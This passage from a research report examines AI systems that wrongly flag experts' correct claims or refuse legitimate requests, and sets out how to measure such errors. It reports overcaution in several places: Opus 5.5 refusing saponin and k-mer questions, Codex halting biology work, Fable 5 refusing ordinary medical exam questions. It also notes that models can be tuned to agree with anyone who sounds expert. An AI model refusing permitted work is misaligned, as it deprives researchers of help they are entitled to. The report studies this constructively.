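The full briefing did not clearly make people more discerning either. It widened the gap between true and false claims by 0.23 points, which was not statistically significant. The gain was 0.42 points on claims that people found unfamiliar and close to zero on familiar ones. This is mildly encouraging for specialists, whose claims are unfamiliar to most readers. However, people reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers, and dropout was higher in the groups that studied the strategies. AI also wrote all the false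 claims, so the results may not apply to falsehoods that people write.

### Do general warnings make people doubt true claims?

Other studies have found that warnings about misinformation can reduce belief in true information, a side effect researchers call *spillover*. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Six of the seven groups saw mock Facebook posts with fact-checks, tips for judging news or coverage of misinformation. All participants then rated the accuracy of three true and two false political statements.

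In the United States, four of the six interventions significantly lowered belief in the true statements, by 0.10 to 0.13 points on a four-point scale. Five lowered belief in the false ones, by 0.14 to 0.37 points. In Poland, four of the six lowered belief in the true statements, but only the fact-checks clearly reduced belief in the false ones. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong.

One of the two fact-checking approaches in the American experiment named the politician or outlet responsible for a false claim. It lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11, so it improved discernment. But if these effects held for every claim a reader saw, and all claims mattered equally, the losses would outweigh the gains for anyone who saw more than about three true claims for each false one. Most people see a far higher proportion of true claims than that.

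These effects may not last. When Hoes and colleagues surveyed the Americans again a week later, the reductions in belief in both false and true statements had disappeared. Repeated warnings could have a more lasting effect, but the experiment used only one exposure. Meta, which has an interest in how people view fact-checking, helped fund the research, and the *Author Correction* by Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) added this to the paper's declaration of interests.

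Evidence about the game *Bad News* is more disputed. Its developers reported a sizeable benefit in *Good News about Bad News*, an experiment with 198 people. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed that experiment and found that players' tendency to call news false rose by 0.47 standard deviations, while their ability to tell true news from false improved by only 0.09, which could easily be chance.

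Supporters point to their larger meta-analysis, which found real gains, but the critics have also run a new test. In one large Indian study, *Bad News* had seemed to improve discernment, but all participants saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, swapped the sets for about half of their 150 Indian participants. They found no significant change in discernment, but also no significant increase in the tendency to call news false. Each set included only two true headlines, so a moderate effect on true news would have been easy to miss.

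Feedback may reduce the side effect. In an experiment by Leder and colleagues with 2,558 people, summarised by Seabrooke and colleagues, some participants only played the game, while others also did exercises with feedback on whether their judgements were right. Those who only played became more inclined to call news false, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for those who also did the exercises. Discernment improved only in the group that did the exercises, and by very little.

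### Is the extra doubt an artefact?

Some of the extra doubt may come from how researchers design these tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, notes that scepticism can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* describes a study in which the game raised people's ratings of true items when the test had equal numbers of true and false items, but not when most were false. People who see mostly false items may reasonably expect the next one to be false.

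The mix of true and false claims in the test cannot be the whole explanation. Hoes and colleagues used more true statements than false ones and still found extra doubt in two countries. In the persuasion-strategy experiment, nearly two-thirds of the claims were false, yet belief in the true ones did not fall. The content of a warning probably matters too.

Labels on individual posts can also have the opposite spillover. Wack and Warren cite an experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which labels on some false headlines made people rate unlabelled headlines as more accurate. Readers seem to have assumed that a headline without a warning had passed a check. On a platform with many labels, a specialist's correct post could therefore gain credibility if unlabelled and lose even more if wrongly labelled.

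The American Psychological Association's statement adds that some training may slightly reduce trust in real news that seems ambiguous. This matters especially for experts, because a correct claim about a rare side effect or an unexpected trial result can sound doubtful to someone outside the field.

### Lay readers and experts' claims

The experiments make it likely that some lay readers would disbelieve a correct medical claim if an AI called it false, but they do not show how many. The 12.75-point fall was measured on political headlines, and many Americans already have firm views on politics. The fall could be larger for a reader who knows nothing about a drug interaction, because she has less reason to resist the verdict. It could be smaller if she knows that the claim came from her own doctor, or if the doctor can explain why the chatbot is wrong.

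Most studies of AI and health misinformation have not measured how readers respond to wrong flags. *When AI fact-checks false short-form health videos* (2025) compared AI and human fact-checkers, but used false videos, which a checker should flag. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, included health topics in an experiment with 480 people, but measured what readers thought of the fact-checks. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, studied whether people trust automated flags more or less than human ones. Measuring trust in a checker doesn't show how much less readers believe a true claim after the checker wrongly flags it.

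Researchers already have a suitable design. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that identify AI-generated images in social media posts. It used both true and false claims, and deliberately showed one group wrong labels. A medical version could show participants correct specialist claims with a "false" verdict, an "unsure" verdict, a confirmation or no verdict. The researchers would have to correct the wrong verdicts before participants left. The need to mislead people about their health, even briefly, may be one reason why the literature lacks such an experiment.

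Such a test should also measure willingness to act and trust in the expert, because a reader might accept that a vaccine works but become less willing to have it, or might trust the doctor less the next time she posts. It is also unknown whether belief recovers when a platform removes a wrong label. The American effects that disappeared within a week suggest that it might, but they came from general warnings about misinformation. A verdict that a particular medicine does not work may affect a patient for longer, especially if she stops taking the medicine as a result.

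## What experts do and say after being flagged or refused

Almost no research has tested the plausible prediction, often made by critics of over-cautious AI, that experts will lose trust in it and stop using it. No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate how a clinician's or scientist's trust changes after an AI system wrongly calls her claim false or refuses her legitimate request.

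Surveys of experts mostly cover faults other than refusals and wrong corrections. *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence* reports that about 59% of the critical care physicians surveyed in China chose knowledge cutoffs from a list of five technical limitations of AI. The list did not include refusals or wrong corrections. SciPinion, which polls scientists, collected 229 answers about which AI assistants experts use at work. None of the explanations SciPinion displays mentions a refusal, but several people who avoid AI at work said they did not trust it. This is weak evidence that refusals are unimportant, because the experts were explaining their choice of model, not listing complaints.

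### Researchers' own accounts

Researchers have described online how AI systems blocked their requests as dangerous, but none of these accounts involves a chatbot telling an expert that a correct claim was false.

One of the most detailed accounts comes from Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, who compared models on a question about clinical metagenomics, the identification of microbes by sequencing the DNA in a patient's sample. Laboratories can first use saponin, a soap-like substance, to burst the human cells so that an enzyme can remove their DNA. Quick, a molecular biologist, asked how this works and why it works best in salty conditions. According to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, which anyone can download. Quick graded Opus 5 at 75% and the open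 models between 60% and 85%.

A researcher whom Opus 5.5 had blocked therefore had good substitutes. One of them produced an answer graded 85% in under four minutes for five cents. But the test does not show that open models are better than Claude. The 85% grades went to models on their "max" effort setting, and on "high", the setting used for Opus, the open models scored 60% to 75%. The test also had only one question, and Quick wrote it, graded the answers and co-signed the post.

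Constantinides also complains that Claude's safeguards are "erratic". Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short stretch of genetic sequence) in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of disease-causing viruses. A researcher can plan around a filter that always blocks virology, but not around one that blocks a textbook definition only on some days.

An unexpected block can also waste time. In the OpenAI forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a user describes leaving Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work overnight before a deadline in August. It stopped with a warning about biological research, and gave the same warning when the user asked for whatever part of the answer was allowed. In the same thread, a self-described virologist in Taiwan reports being blocked after asking whether infected cells become more acidic. The virologist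 pays for a personal account, could not get special access without an institutional one, and says the policy "forces me to switch to other AI services".

ChatGPT and Claude also limited how much they helped a researcher responding to a Nigerian government call for Lassa fever vaccines. The Chinese model DeepSeek helped much more, and the researcher continued the project with it. The researcher still supports biological safeguards.

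Others had similar trouble with Fable 5 soon after its launch. A biodefence newsletter writer reported in *Five Things* (2026) that the model would not even interpret some laboratory measurements. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that it refused to answer ordinary medical exam questions.

These reports cannot show how many experts have such problems. If 1% of 100,000 researchers have had a project blocked and 1% of those complain online, the result is ten posts. The result is the same if 20% have had a project blocked but only one in 2,000 of those complains. The low refusal rates in SecureBio's benchmark are a better guide to how often simple questions fail. Nobody has verified that the forum users are researchers, and some of those who switched might have done so anyway to save money.

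### Drug-safety alerts that doctors ignore

Hospitals have far more experience with computers that wrongly object to experts' decisions. Prescribing software often interrupts doctors with an alert when they prescribe a drug that could interact with another the patient takes. Many of these alerts are irrelevant to the patient, and doctors can usually override them.

Doctors usually override drug-interaction alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a study by Phansalkar and colleagues in which doctors in different health systems overrode 49% to 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, which left about four significant alerts per admission. The centre cut the volume by 75%, and staff accepted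 the new system more readily. If the cut removed only insignificant alerts, the share that were significant rose from one in 12 to about one in three.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding alerts can become a habit, so that doctors also miss the ones that could prevent harm. Similarly, a specialist who has seen a chatbot wrongly dispute several of her statements might ignore it when it points out a real mistake.

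Some overrides appear to be careful decisions, so a high override rate does not prove that doctors distrust the system. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts warning that a patient's genes affect how the body processes certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts. The paper's counts imply that they accepted 96% when the patient had no record of taking such a painkiller before, but only 40% when the patient had. A doctor who knows that a patient has tolerated a drug has some reason to dismiss the warning, though not always a good one. Acceptance was about 60% in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of growing alert fatigue.

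How the software presents an objection also matters. At a hospital described in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, the system stopped 97% of prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those with a warning and 1% of those with a reminder. The three levels covered different kinds of problem, so the wording alone does not explain the gap. How easily a doctor could continue probably affected these figures at least as much as trust in the advice did.

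Doctors who override most drug interaction alerts may still want them. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes override rates of up to 90%, but also that health professionals generally favour the alerts and prefer them to looking up interactions themselves. This may not apply to chatbots, because a doctor can dismiss an alert with a click and prescribe as planned, while a researcher whose request is blocked gets nothing. The researcher can also switch to another tool, but a doctor usually has to use the hospital's prescribing software.

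### Do people abandon an algorithm after it makes a mistake?

Psychologists have studied a more general version of this question. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey introduced the term *algorithm aversion* for a pattern in a series of experiments where participants chose whether to rely on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person.

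In 2018 the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency to algorithm aversion, *algorithm appreciation*, in which laypeople gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professional national security forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their estimates less accurate.

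This suggests that experts may be harder to win over, but it does not show that they react more strongly to an error, because they may start out more confident in their own judgement. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked 6,749 scientists to rate research ideas that AI had generated based on their own papers. Senior scientists were less willing to adopt the ideas but did not rate the ideas' quality lower, so their reluctance had some cause other than finding more faults.

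Other experts show no clear aversion to answers from language models. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians gave similar ratings to answers to real clinical questions whether they knew a language model had written them or did not know if the author was a model or a person. But the study used a different set of answers in each stage and did not test what happens after a physician catches a mistake.

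An experiment by Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, comes closer. They showed 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional patients each, every one with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After accepting or rejecting each one, participants learned whether it had been correct and won or lost points accordingly.

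Participants accepted about two-thirds of the algorithm's recommendations, including half of the wrong ones, rather than quickly abandoning it after seeing its errors. Their trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale between the first patient and the last, and in one of the two series of cases it did not clearly fall. They rejected 16% of the correct recommendations, though this figure includes some cases in which the system recorded no decision.

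The study had no comparison group with a reliable AI, so even the small decline could be due to tiredness. It was also a pilot study, and nobody checked the participants' credentials. More importantly for this section, participants were judging advice about invented patients, often without being sure of the answer. An immunologist told that her correct statement about her own field is false knows at once that the system is wrong, and may find that error harder to forgive.

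### How a refusal is worded

Developers may be able to make unavoidable refusals less frustrating. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Wester and colleagues, in which people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or directed them elsewhere.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how 480 people in the United States reacted to different responses to a request. Participants imagined having either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking. Their requests received a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, an offer of related information, a vague partial answer or a full answer. Participants liked full answers best and flat refusals least. Partial answers lowered ratings such as helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the system again less than half as much as flat refusals did.

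That advice could backfire with experts. The partial answers were deliberately vague and did not indicate that anything was missing. A layperson might find such a reply polite, but a toxicologist who needs a specific figure would get nothing useful from it and might waste time rewording the question before realising that the system would not answer. If the system openly refused and gave a reason, she would at least know to look elsewhere.

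In the experiment, participants playing someone with a harmful motive reacted even more negatively to refusals than those playing someone with a harmless one, so annoyance is poor evidence that a refusal was wrong.

Explaining refusals helps less when they are common. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 Americans rate an AI's replies to 18 general questions. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. With two refusals, adding a reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 out of five. With four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be chance. Participants were also more satisfied with wrong answers than with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

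Yet the refusals did not detectably lower people's opinion of the system. At the end, participants rated it on 13 measures, including trustworthiness, usefulness and whether they intended to use it again, and the average rating was about the same in every group. But participants who strongly disliked uncertainty preferred the system that never refused.

Zheng and colleagues did find that refusals made people less willing to use the system again, but they asked immediately after each reply. Nahar and colleagues asked once, after a session in which the system answered most questions. A single refusal may therefore matter less once people have seen the system answer others. That would not help a virologist whose questions nearly all fall in a restricted area. The refusals in the later study also cited missing or conflicting information, and an expert might resent a refusal more if it implies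 that she could be dangerous.

### Doctors and scientists who say they were silenced

For *Censorship and Suppression of Covid-19 Heterodoxy* (2022), Shir-Raz, Elisha and colleagues interviewed doctors and scientists from several countries who had challenged official views on COVID-19 and said they had been censored or suppressed. The researchers concluded that media organisations, and technology companies in particular, played a central role in trying to stifle debate.

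The interviews are evidence of how these people experienced the dispute. They cannot show how common censorship was, because the researchers selected participants who reported it. They also cannot show whether dissenting experts fared worse than those who agreed with health authorities, because the study had no comparison group.

Some of the participants' claims were also disputed or wrong. The blog Respectful Insolence argues that the interviewees were cranks who called criticism defamation and quality control censorship. The post is openly hostile, but it raises a fair objection. A critical article, a journal's rejection and a platform's removal of a post are different events, and only the last resembles the flags discussed here. A doctor who is sincerely mistaken can feel as silenced as one who is right, so we cannot judge from that feeling whether a flag was wrongful.

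The study's subtitle, *Tactics and Counter-Tactics*, refers partly to how the participants fought back. The BMJ and Cochrane also protested publicly. But experts who quietly stopped posting are harder to find, so we can learn almost nothing from these cases about how often a wrong label makes an expert withdraw.

### Does annoyance make experts leave?

The prediction that experts will leave depends on several claims. The first, that refusals annoy people, has good support. Both experiments on refusals found that they annoyed laypeople, and LatchBio quotes a bioengineer whose "daily experience is one of frustration".

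LatchBio goes further, saying that refusals reduce trust in AI tools. That is less certain, partly because "trust" can mean two things. An expert may doubt that the answers are correct, or doubt that the tool will answer when she needs it. The Codex user's complaint is about the second. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, refusing some questions did not make people consider a system's other answers less accurate. A wrong verdict on a correct claim could damage the first kind of trust more than a refusal would, because it is an error in the answer itself.

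Low trust does not reliably stop people from using AI. Scientists expressed less trust in AI in 2025 than a year earlier, according to a survey by the publisher Wiley that Wilkins describes in Futurism. In a *Nature* survey of 1,907 scientists, reported by BizPac Review (2026), almost 48% felt negative about AI, but almost 60% of researchers thought they would fall behind without it. Neither result is about refusals, but they suggest that many scientists will keep using a tool they dislike if they think their competitors are using it.

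Some users on the OpenAI forum have stayed with its products despite the restrictions. An immunology student says the safeguards limit half of their work, but that they stay because ChatGPT's most expensive version understands instructions better than its rivals. Someone studying diabetes plans to return to Claude "once I lose patience". A Codex user was still only considering cancelling about a year after first reporting the same kind of block.

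Experts can also switch models without losing trust in the first one. Constantinides and Quick gave Opus 5 a good grade and still advise researchers in restricted fields to have a backup model. For them, a cheap alternative that answers is reason enough to move a blocked task to it. Switching for particular tasks is therefore the best-supported change in behaviour, though the evidence is a handful of accounts. Developers might not notice it in their subscription figures, because a researcher can keep paying for Claude while sending her virology questions to DeepSeek.

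It is not known whether experts stop correcting AI systems after being flagged or refused. Some persist after the first failure, since the Codex user complained twice and the immunology student proposed a yearly check of researchers' identity and publications. But a forum thread includes only people who still think complaining is worthwhile. To find out how many have given up, a company would have to follow experts from before their first wrongful flag or refusal and record whether they continue to report errors.

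## How to measure wrongful flags

None of the studies described so far tests a finished AI product on correct specialist claims, records each way the product mishandles them, and also measures how it handles false claims of the same kind. A company or research group could build such a test with existing methods.

### Choosing and pairing the claims

Testers should start with a random sample of real claims by specialists, from sources such as guideline recommendations, conference abstracts and clinicians' questions to the product. A collection of notorious mistakes would show how a system fails but not how often. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) had people check 100 answers from biomedical fact-checking models, deliberately including many that looked wrong, and warn that the resulting error rates do not describe the models' answers in general.

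The sample should include settled, new and surprising claims, with separate results for each group. Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of settled claims, 10% of new ones and 7% of surprising ones. A test with equal numbers of each gives an average of 6%. But if 85% of what specialists say is settled, 10% is new and 5% is surprising, the rate in actual use is 2.2%.

Every true claim needs a false partner with similar wording and difficulty. For example, "In 2024 the WHO lowered its treatment threshold for hepatitis B patients with raised ALT to 2,000 units" could be paired with the same sentence ending in "200 units". Testers could show the pairs to doctors from other specialties, without letting them look anything up. If these doctors nearly always pick the true claim, the false ones are too implausible. Both claims should come from the same kind of speaker. If only the true ones came from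 "a liver specialist", a model could score well by accepting any claim from someone with a title.

The testers should record when each claim was made and when the evidence for it appeared. In the experiment with ChatGPT and 40 headlines, the true headlines were more recent than the false ones. DeVerna and colleagues suggest that the model may have recognised false headlines more easily because its training data was more likely to include them. Pairing true and false headlines by date would have ruled out this explanation. The testers can also use the dates to find which labels to recheck when a guideline changes.

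### Keeping the experts' disagreement

At least three specialists in the field should independently review the evidence and label each claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled. The testers should keep every label, not just the majority's. If three of five experts label a claim as supported, a majority vote counts it as true, and a model that flags it is scored as making a wrongful flag even though two experts disagreed with the majority. The fairer approach is to base the main results on claims where the experts agree and report the contested ones separately.

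The test should also include unsettled claims, for which "not enough evidence" is the right answer. Deka and Singh's test set has 406 of these among its 1,752 claims. Without them, a model could always give a firm verdict without lowering its score.

### Running the product people use

Testers should run the same claims through the deployed product, with its filters and search tool, and through the bare model. The difference shows how much the filters and search tool together change the number of wrongful flags. On LatchBio's routine biology tasks, for instance, GPT-5.5's filter caused ten times as many refusals as the model itself.

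Filters can change without notice, as Gemini 3.1 Pro's seems to have done within weeks. Testers should therefore record the date and version number for every answer, and rerun a fixed set of claims at intervals to detect changes. Search results also vary. Deka and Singh retrieved documents once and gave every model the stored copies. This is the best way to compare models, but only a live search shows what users get.

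A test should present each claim in several wordings, such as a neutral question, a specialist's statement and a request to check a post. Deka and Singh gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, the same claims with four different prompts, and its accuracy ranged from 37% to 46%.

A model may also have seen the test during training. Deka and Singh found that 588 of their test claims shared evidence with the training set. Removing 591 overlapping claims lowered the average score of the language models they had trained by 0.6 points out of 100. But it lowered the score of models they had not trained by 3.8 points, so the removed claims were probably easier. A drop in score after removing suspect claims is therefore weak evidence of a leak. Keeping part of the test private and writing new claims for each round is better protection.

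### Rescoring the 20 true headlines

The headline experiment shows how much the scoring rule matters. ChatGPT called four of the 20 true headlines false, a wrongful flag rate of 20%. The rate rises to 57% if we leave out the 13 unsure answers, as many accuracy figures do. If we instead count every true headline that ChatGPT failed to confirm, the rate is 85%.

DeVerna and colleagues later put the same headlines to ChatGPT 3.5 in three other ways, using OpenAI's programming interface:

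| Set-up | True headlines called true | Unsure | Called false | Reported accuracy, all 40 headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website, 2023 | 3 | 13 | 4 | 84% |
| Interface, 2024, same question | 1 | 19 | 0 | 100% |
| Interface, "true" or "false" only | 7 | 0 | 13 | 63% |
| As above, with reasons | 8 | 0 | 12 | 65% |

The set-up with 100% accuracy confirmed only one of the 20 true headlines. Its score is perfect because the calculation excludes unsure answers, which leaves only nine of the 40 headlines. The second and third rows differ only in the prompt, but the number of true headlines called false rose from none to 13. The researchers tested each headline only once on the website version, and OpenAI has since withdrawn that version, so nobody can check how much its answers would have varied.

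A report on a checker should therefore give separate rates for false verdicts, withheld verdicts and refusals, each as a share of all the true claims. The website version called 20% of the true claims false, withheld a verdict on 65%, refused none and confirmed the remaining 15%. The report should also break down the results for the false headlines in this way.

Whether "unsure" is a mistake depends on what the testers want to know. Many of ChatGPT's unsure answers included a statement that it had no information about the event, which was accurate for a model without a search tool. Testers should compare the answer with the evidence the model had if they are judging its reasoning, but with the evidence that existed that day if they are judging the product, because a specialist who needs confirmation doesn't get it whether or not the model had the evidence.

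### Who grades the answers

Testing 1,000 claims in three wordings on both the product and the bare model produces 6,000 answers, so testers will want a language model to grade them. They usually justify this with *Cohen's kappa*, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Deka and Singh had two master's students in biotechnology rate whether the verdict in each of 100 answers was correct. The students agreed on 69 answers, a kappa of only 0.27. The study also used GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges. On the 69 answers where the students agreed, one model agreed with them 86% of the time (a kappa of 0.65) and the other only 20% of the time (0.11). The second model's figures are hard to explain unless it often answered "uncertain", which the instructions allowed. Much of the disagreement may therefore have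 been about when to withhold judgement. The sample was also unusually difficult, so graders would probably agree more often on ordinary answers.

Qualified clinicians also disagree with each other. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.47 for agreement between two independent clinicians on 50 answers. All four model judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician. GPT-5.5 approved 17 answers that this clinician rejected, and requiring all four judges to approve an answer roughly halved that number.

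A model judge may do well on one task and badly on another. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that Claude agreed with physicians 91% of the time on one set of emergency cases, but only about 30% of the time on a set of well-known diagnostic cases. According to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human graders when it validated medical concepts, but 0.24 when researchers had altered the concepts. The lower figure is especially worrying for a paired test, because its false claims are altered versions of true ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a model judge against physicians separately for each criterion.

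An automated judge can agree with people on nearly every answer and still badly misstate the rate of a rare error. Suppose a product wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 true claims. A judge that detects 19 of these but mistakes 3% of the other 980 answers for flags would count about 48. It would agree with human graders on 97% of answers, yet put the error rate at 4.8% instead of 2%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) shows that a judge's raw scores are not safe for statistical tests even when its agreement with human graders is high. It recommends correcting the scores with human grades for a random subset of answers. In the simplest version, testers measure the judge's error in the subset and subtract it from the overall result. For example, if the judge finds wrongful flags in 5% of the subset and people find them in 2%, the judge overcounts by 3 percentage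 points, so an overall rate of 4.8% is corrected to 1.8%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, but if 2% of answers contain a wrongful flag, a sample of 15 would probably include none. Measuring such a rare error takes hundreds of human grades.

### How many true claims are enough?

If the 20 true headlines were a random sample, four errors would be compatible with an underlying error rate of about 6% to 44% (95% interval, exact Clopper-Pearson method). The Wilson interval, which is usually a little narrower, is 8% to 42%.

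The best-known formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 2.5% to 37.5% here. It fails when a test finds no wrongful flags. GPT-4o accepted all ten true claims in Ryan and colleagues' test, so the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the model never flags a true claim. But a model that wrongly flags 26% of true claims would still accept all ten about one time in 20 (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05), so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 26%.

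Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested methods for calculating confidence intervals on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. Even with 100 questions, the best-known formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Arawjo warns against the bootstrap, another popular method, for tests with fewer than 100 items.

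The number of claims needed to detect a 2% rate depends on what "detect" means. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, the testers need *n* true claims such that

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives *n* = 149. By the same calculation, a checker that makes no errors on 149 claims has shown that its rate is probably below 2%. A handy approximation, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for drug side effects, is that the upper bound after no events in *n* cases is 3/*n*.

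Requiring no errors in 149 claims is a harsh standard, because a checker with a true error rate of 1% would fail it 78% of the time. With 1,000 claims, testers could allow up to 12 errors and still conclude that the rate is below 2%, and the same checker would pass about 79% of the time. Measuring a 2% rate to within about one percentage point takes around 750 claims. Testers need these sample sizes for each group they report separately, so a test that covers settled, new and surprising claims needs three times as many.

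The calculations also assume that the claims are independent. If 150 claims come from 30 guidelines, five from each, a model that has missed an update to one guideline may get all five of its claims wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between claims from the same guideline, the 150 claims are equivalent to only about 68 independent ones, and a result with no errors would rule out only rates above 4%. Similarly, asking about the same claim ten times still tests only one claim.

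### Comparing two checkers on both errors

Suppose an operator can choose between two checkers for the earlier stream of 10,000 posts, of which 200 are false. Checker A, from that example, has 95% sensitivity and specificity, so it misses 10 false posts and wrongly flags 490 true ones. Checker B has 70% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it misses 60 and wrongly flags 98. If a wrongful flag does 1 unit of harm and a miss does *r* units, the total harm is 490 + 10*r* for A and 98 + 60*r* for B.

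| Cost of a miss (*r*) | Checker A | Checker B | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 158 | 200 |
| 5 | 540 | 398 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 590 | 698 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 990 | 3,098 | 10,000 |

Checker B is better until a miss is about 7.8 times as bad as a wrongful flag, and checker A is better beyond that. A company could make either checker look better by publishing only one row.

The crossover also depends on the base rate. In the specialists' stream, where only 0.2% of posts are false, A is the better choice only if a miss is at least 80 times as bad as a wrongful flag. On a paired test with equal numbers of true and false claims, A would be the better choice unless a *wrongful flag* was more than six times as bad as a miss. Testers therefore have to weight their results by the real base rate before they compare total harm. Medical researchers have the same problem when they study fixed numbers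 of sick and healthy people, and *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) adapts the method described below for use in such studies.

*Decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, expresses the comparison as a *net benefit*:

net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *w*

Here *w* is the harm of a wrongful flag divided by the harm of a miss, or 1/*r*. When a miss is five times as bad as a wrongful flag, A's net benefit is 0.95 × 0.02 − 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.0092, or 92 per 10,000 posts. B's is 120, which makes it as useful as a checker that catches 120 false posts per 10,000 and never flags a true one. When a miss is ten times as bad, A scores 141 and B 130. When the two errors are equally bad, A scores −300, so the platform would be better off with no checker than with A.

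In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recommend plotting net benefit across the range of preferences that reasonable people might have, alongside the results of acting on every case and on none. For prostate biopsies, they end the range at a 20% risk of serious cancer because they think no one could reasonably demand a higher risk before agreeing to a biopsy. A platform could ask clinicians and patients to agree on a range for health posts, ideally before anyone has seen which checker does better within it.

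So far both checkers have had fixed thresholds. If A gives each post a score, its operator can raise the threshold until A catches 70% of false posts, as B does. Under the earlier bell-curve assumptions, A would then wrongly flag about 28 true posts, compared with B's 98. If B's operator instead lowered its threshold to catch 95% of false posts, B would wrongly flag about 1,100 true posts, compared with 490 for A at its original threshold. A is therefore the better checker at every cost ratio, and B looked better at some ratios only because A's threshold was wrong for them.

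A report should show the full ROC curve whenever the system produces scores, along with specificity at a few fixed levels of sensitivity. A single level isn't enough because real curves can cross, so the checker with higher specificity at one level may have lower specificity at another. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes a related plot, the *cost curve*, which shows how the expected cost of using a checker changes with the base rate and the relative cost of the errors.

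A good ROC curve does not guarantee good decisions, because it depends only on how the checker ranks claims. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by ten leaves its ranking unchanged but gives a patient with a 40% risk of cancer an estimate of 4%. Many chatbots return only a verdict in words, so testers can place them at just one point on the plot. The most useful summary is then the net benefit at that point, calculated for a range of ratios between the harm of a wrongful flag and the harm of a missed false claim.

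### Models that accept everything

If a test counts only wrongful flags, a developer can easily improve the model's score by training it to agree with anyone who sounds like an expert. A paired test can prevent this by matching each true claim with a false one and giving credit only when the model accepts the true claim and rejects the false one. A model that always agrees or always objects scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25%.

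The testers should also dispute some of the model's correct verdicts, as the UCL and UNESCO researchers did with climate answers. They should do this for both true and false claims, and count how often the model changes its verdict.

By the same principle, developers should count an update as an improvement only if it wrongly flags fewer true claims than the old version while rejecting at least as many of their false partners. Because both versions answer the same questions, only the claims they judge differently matter. If the new version clears 12 true claims that the old one flagged, and flags four that the old one cleared, the test that Arawjo recommends for such pairs gives a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A drop from, say, 20 wrongful flags to 12 could easily be partly luck.
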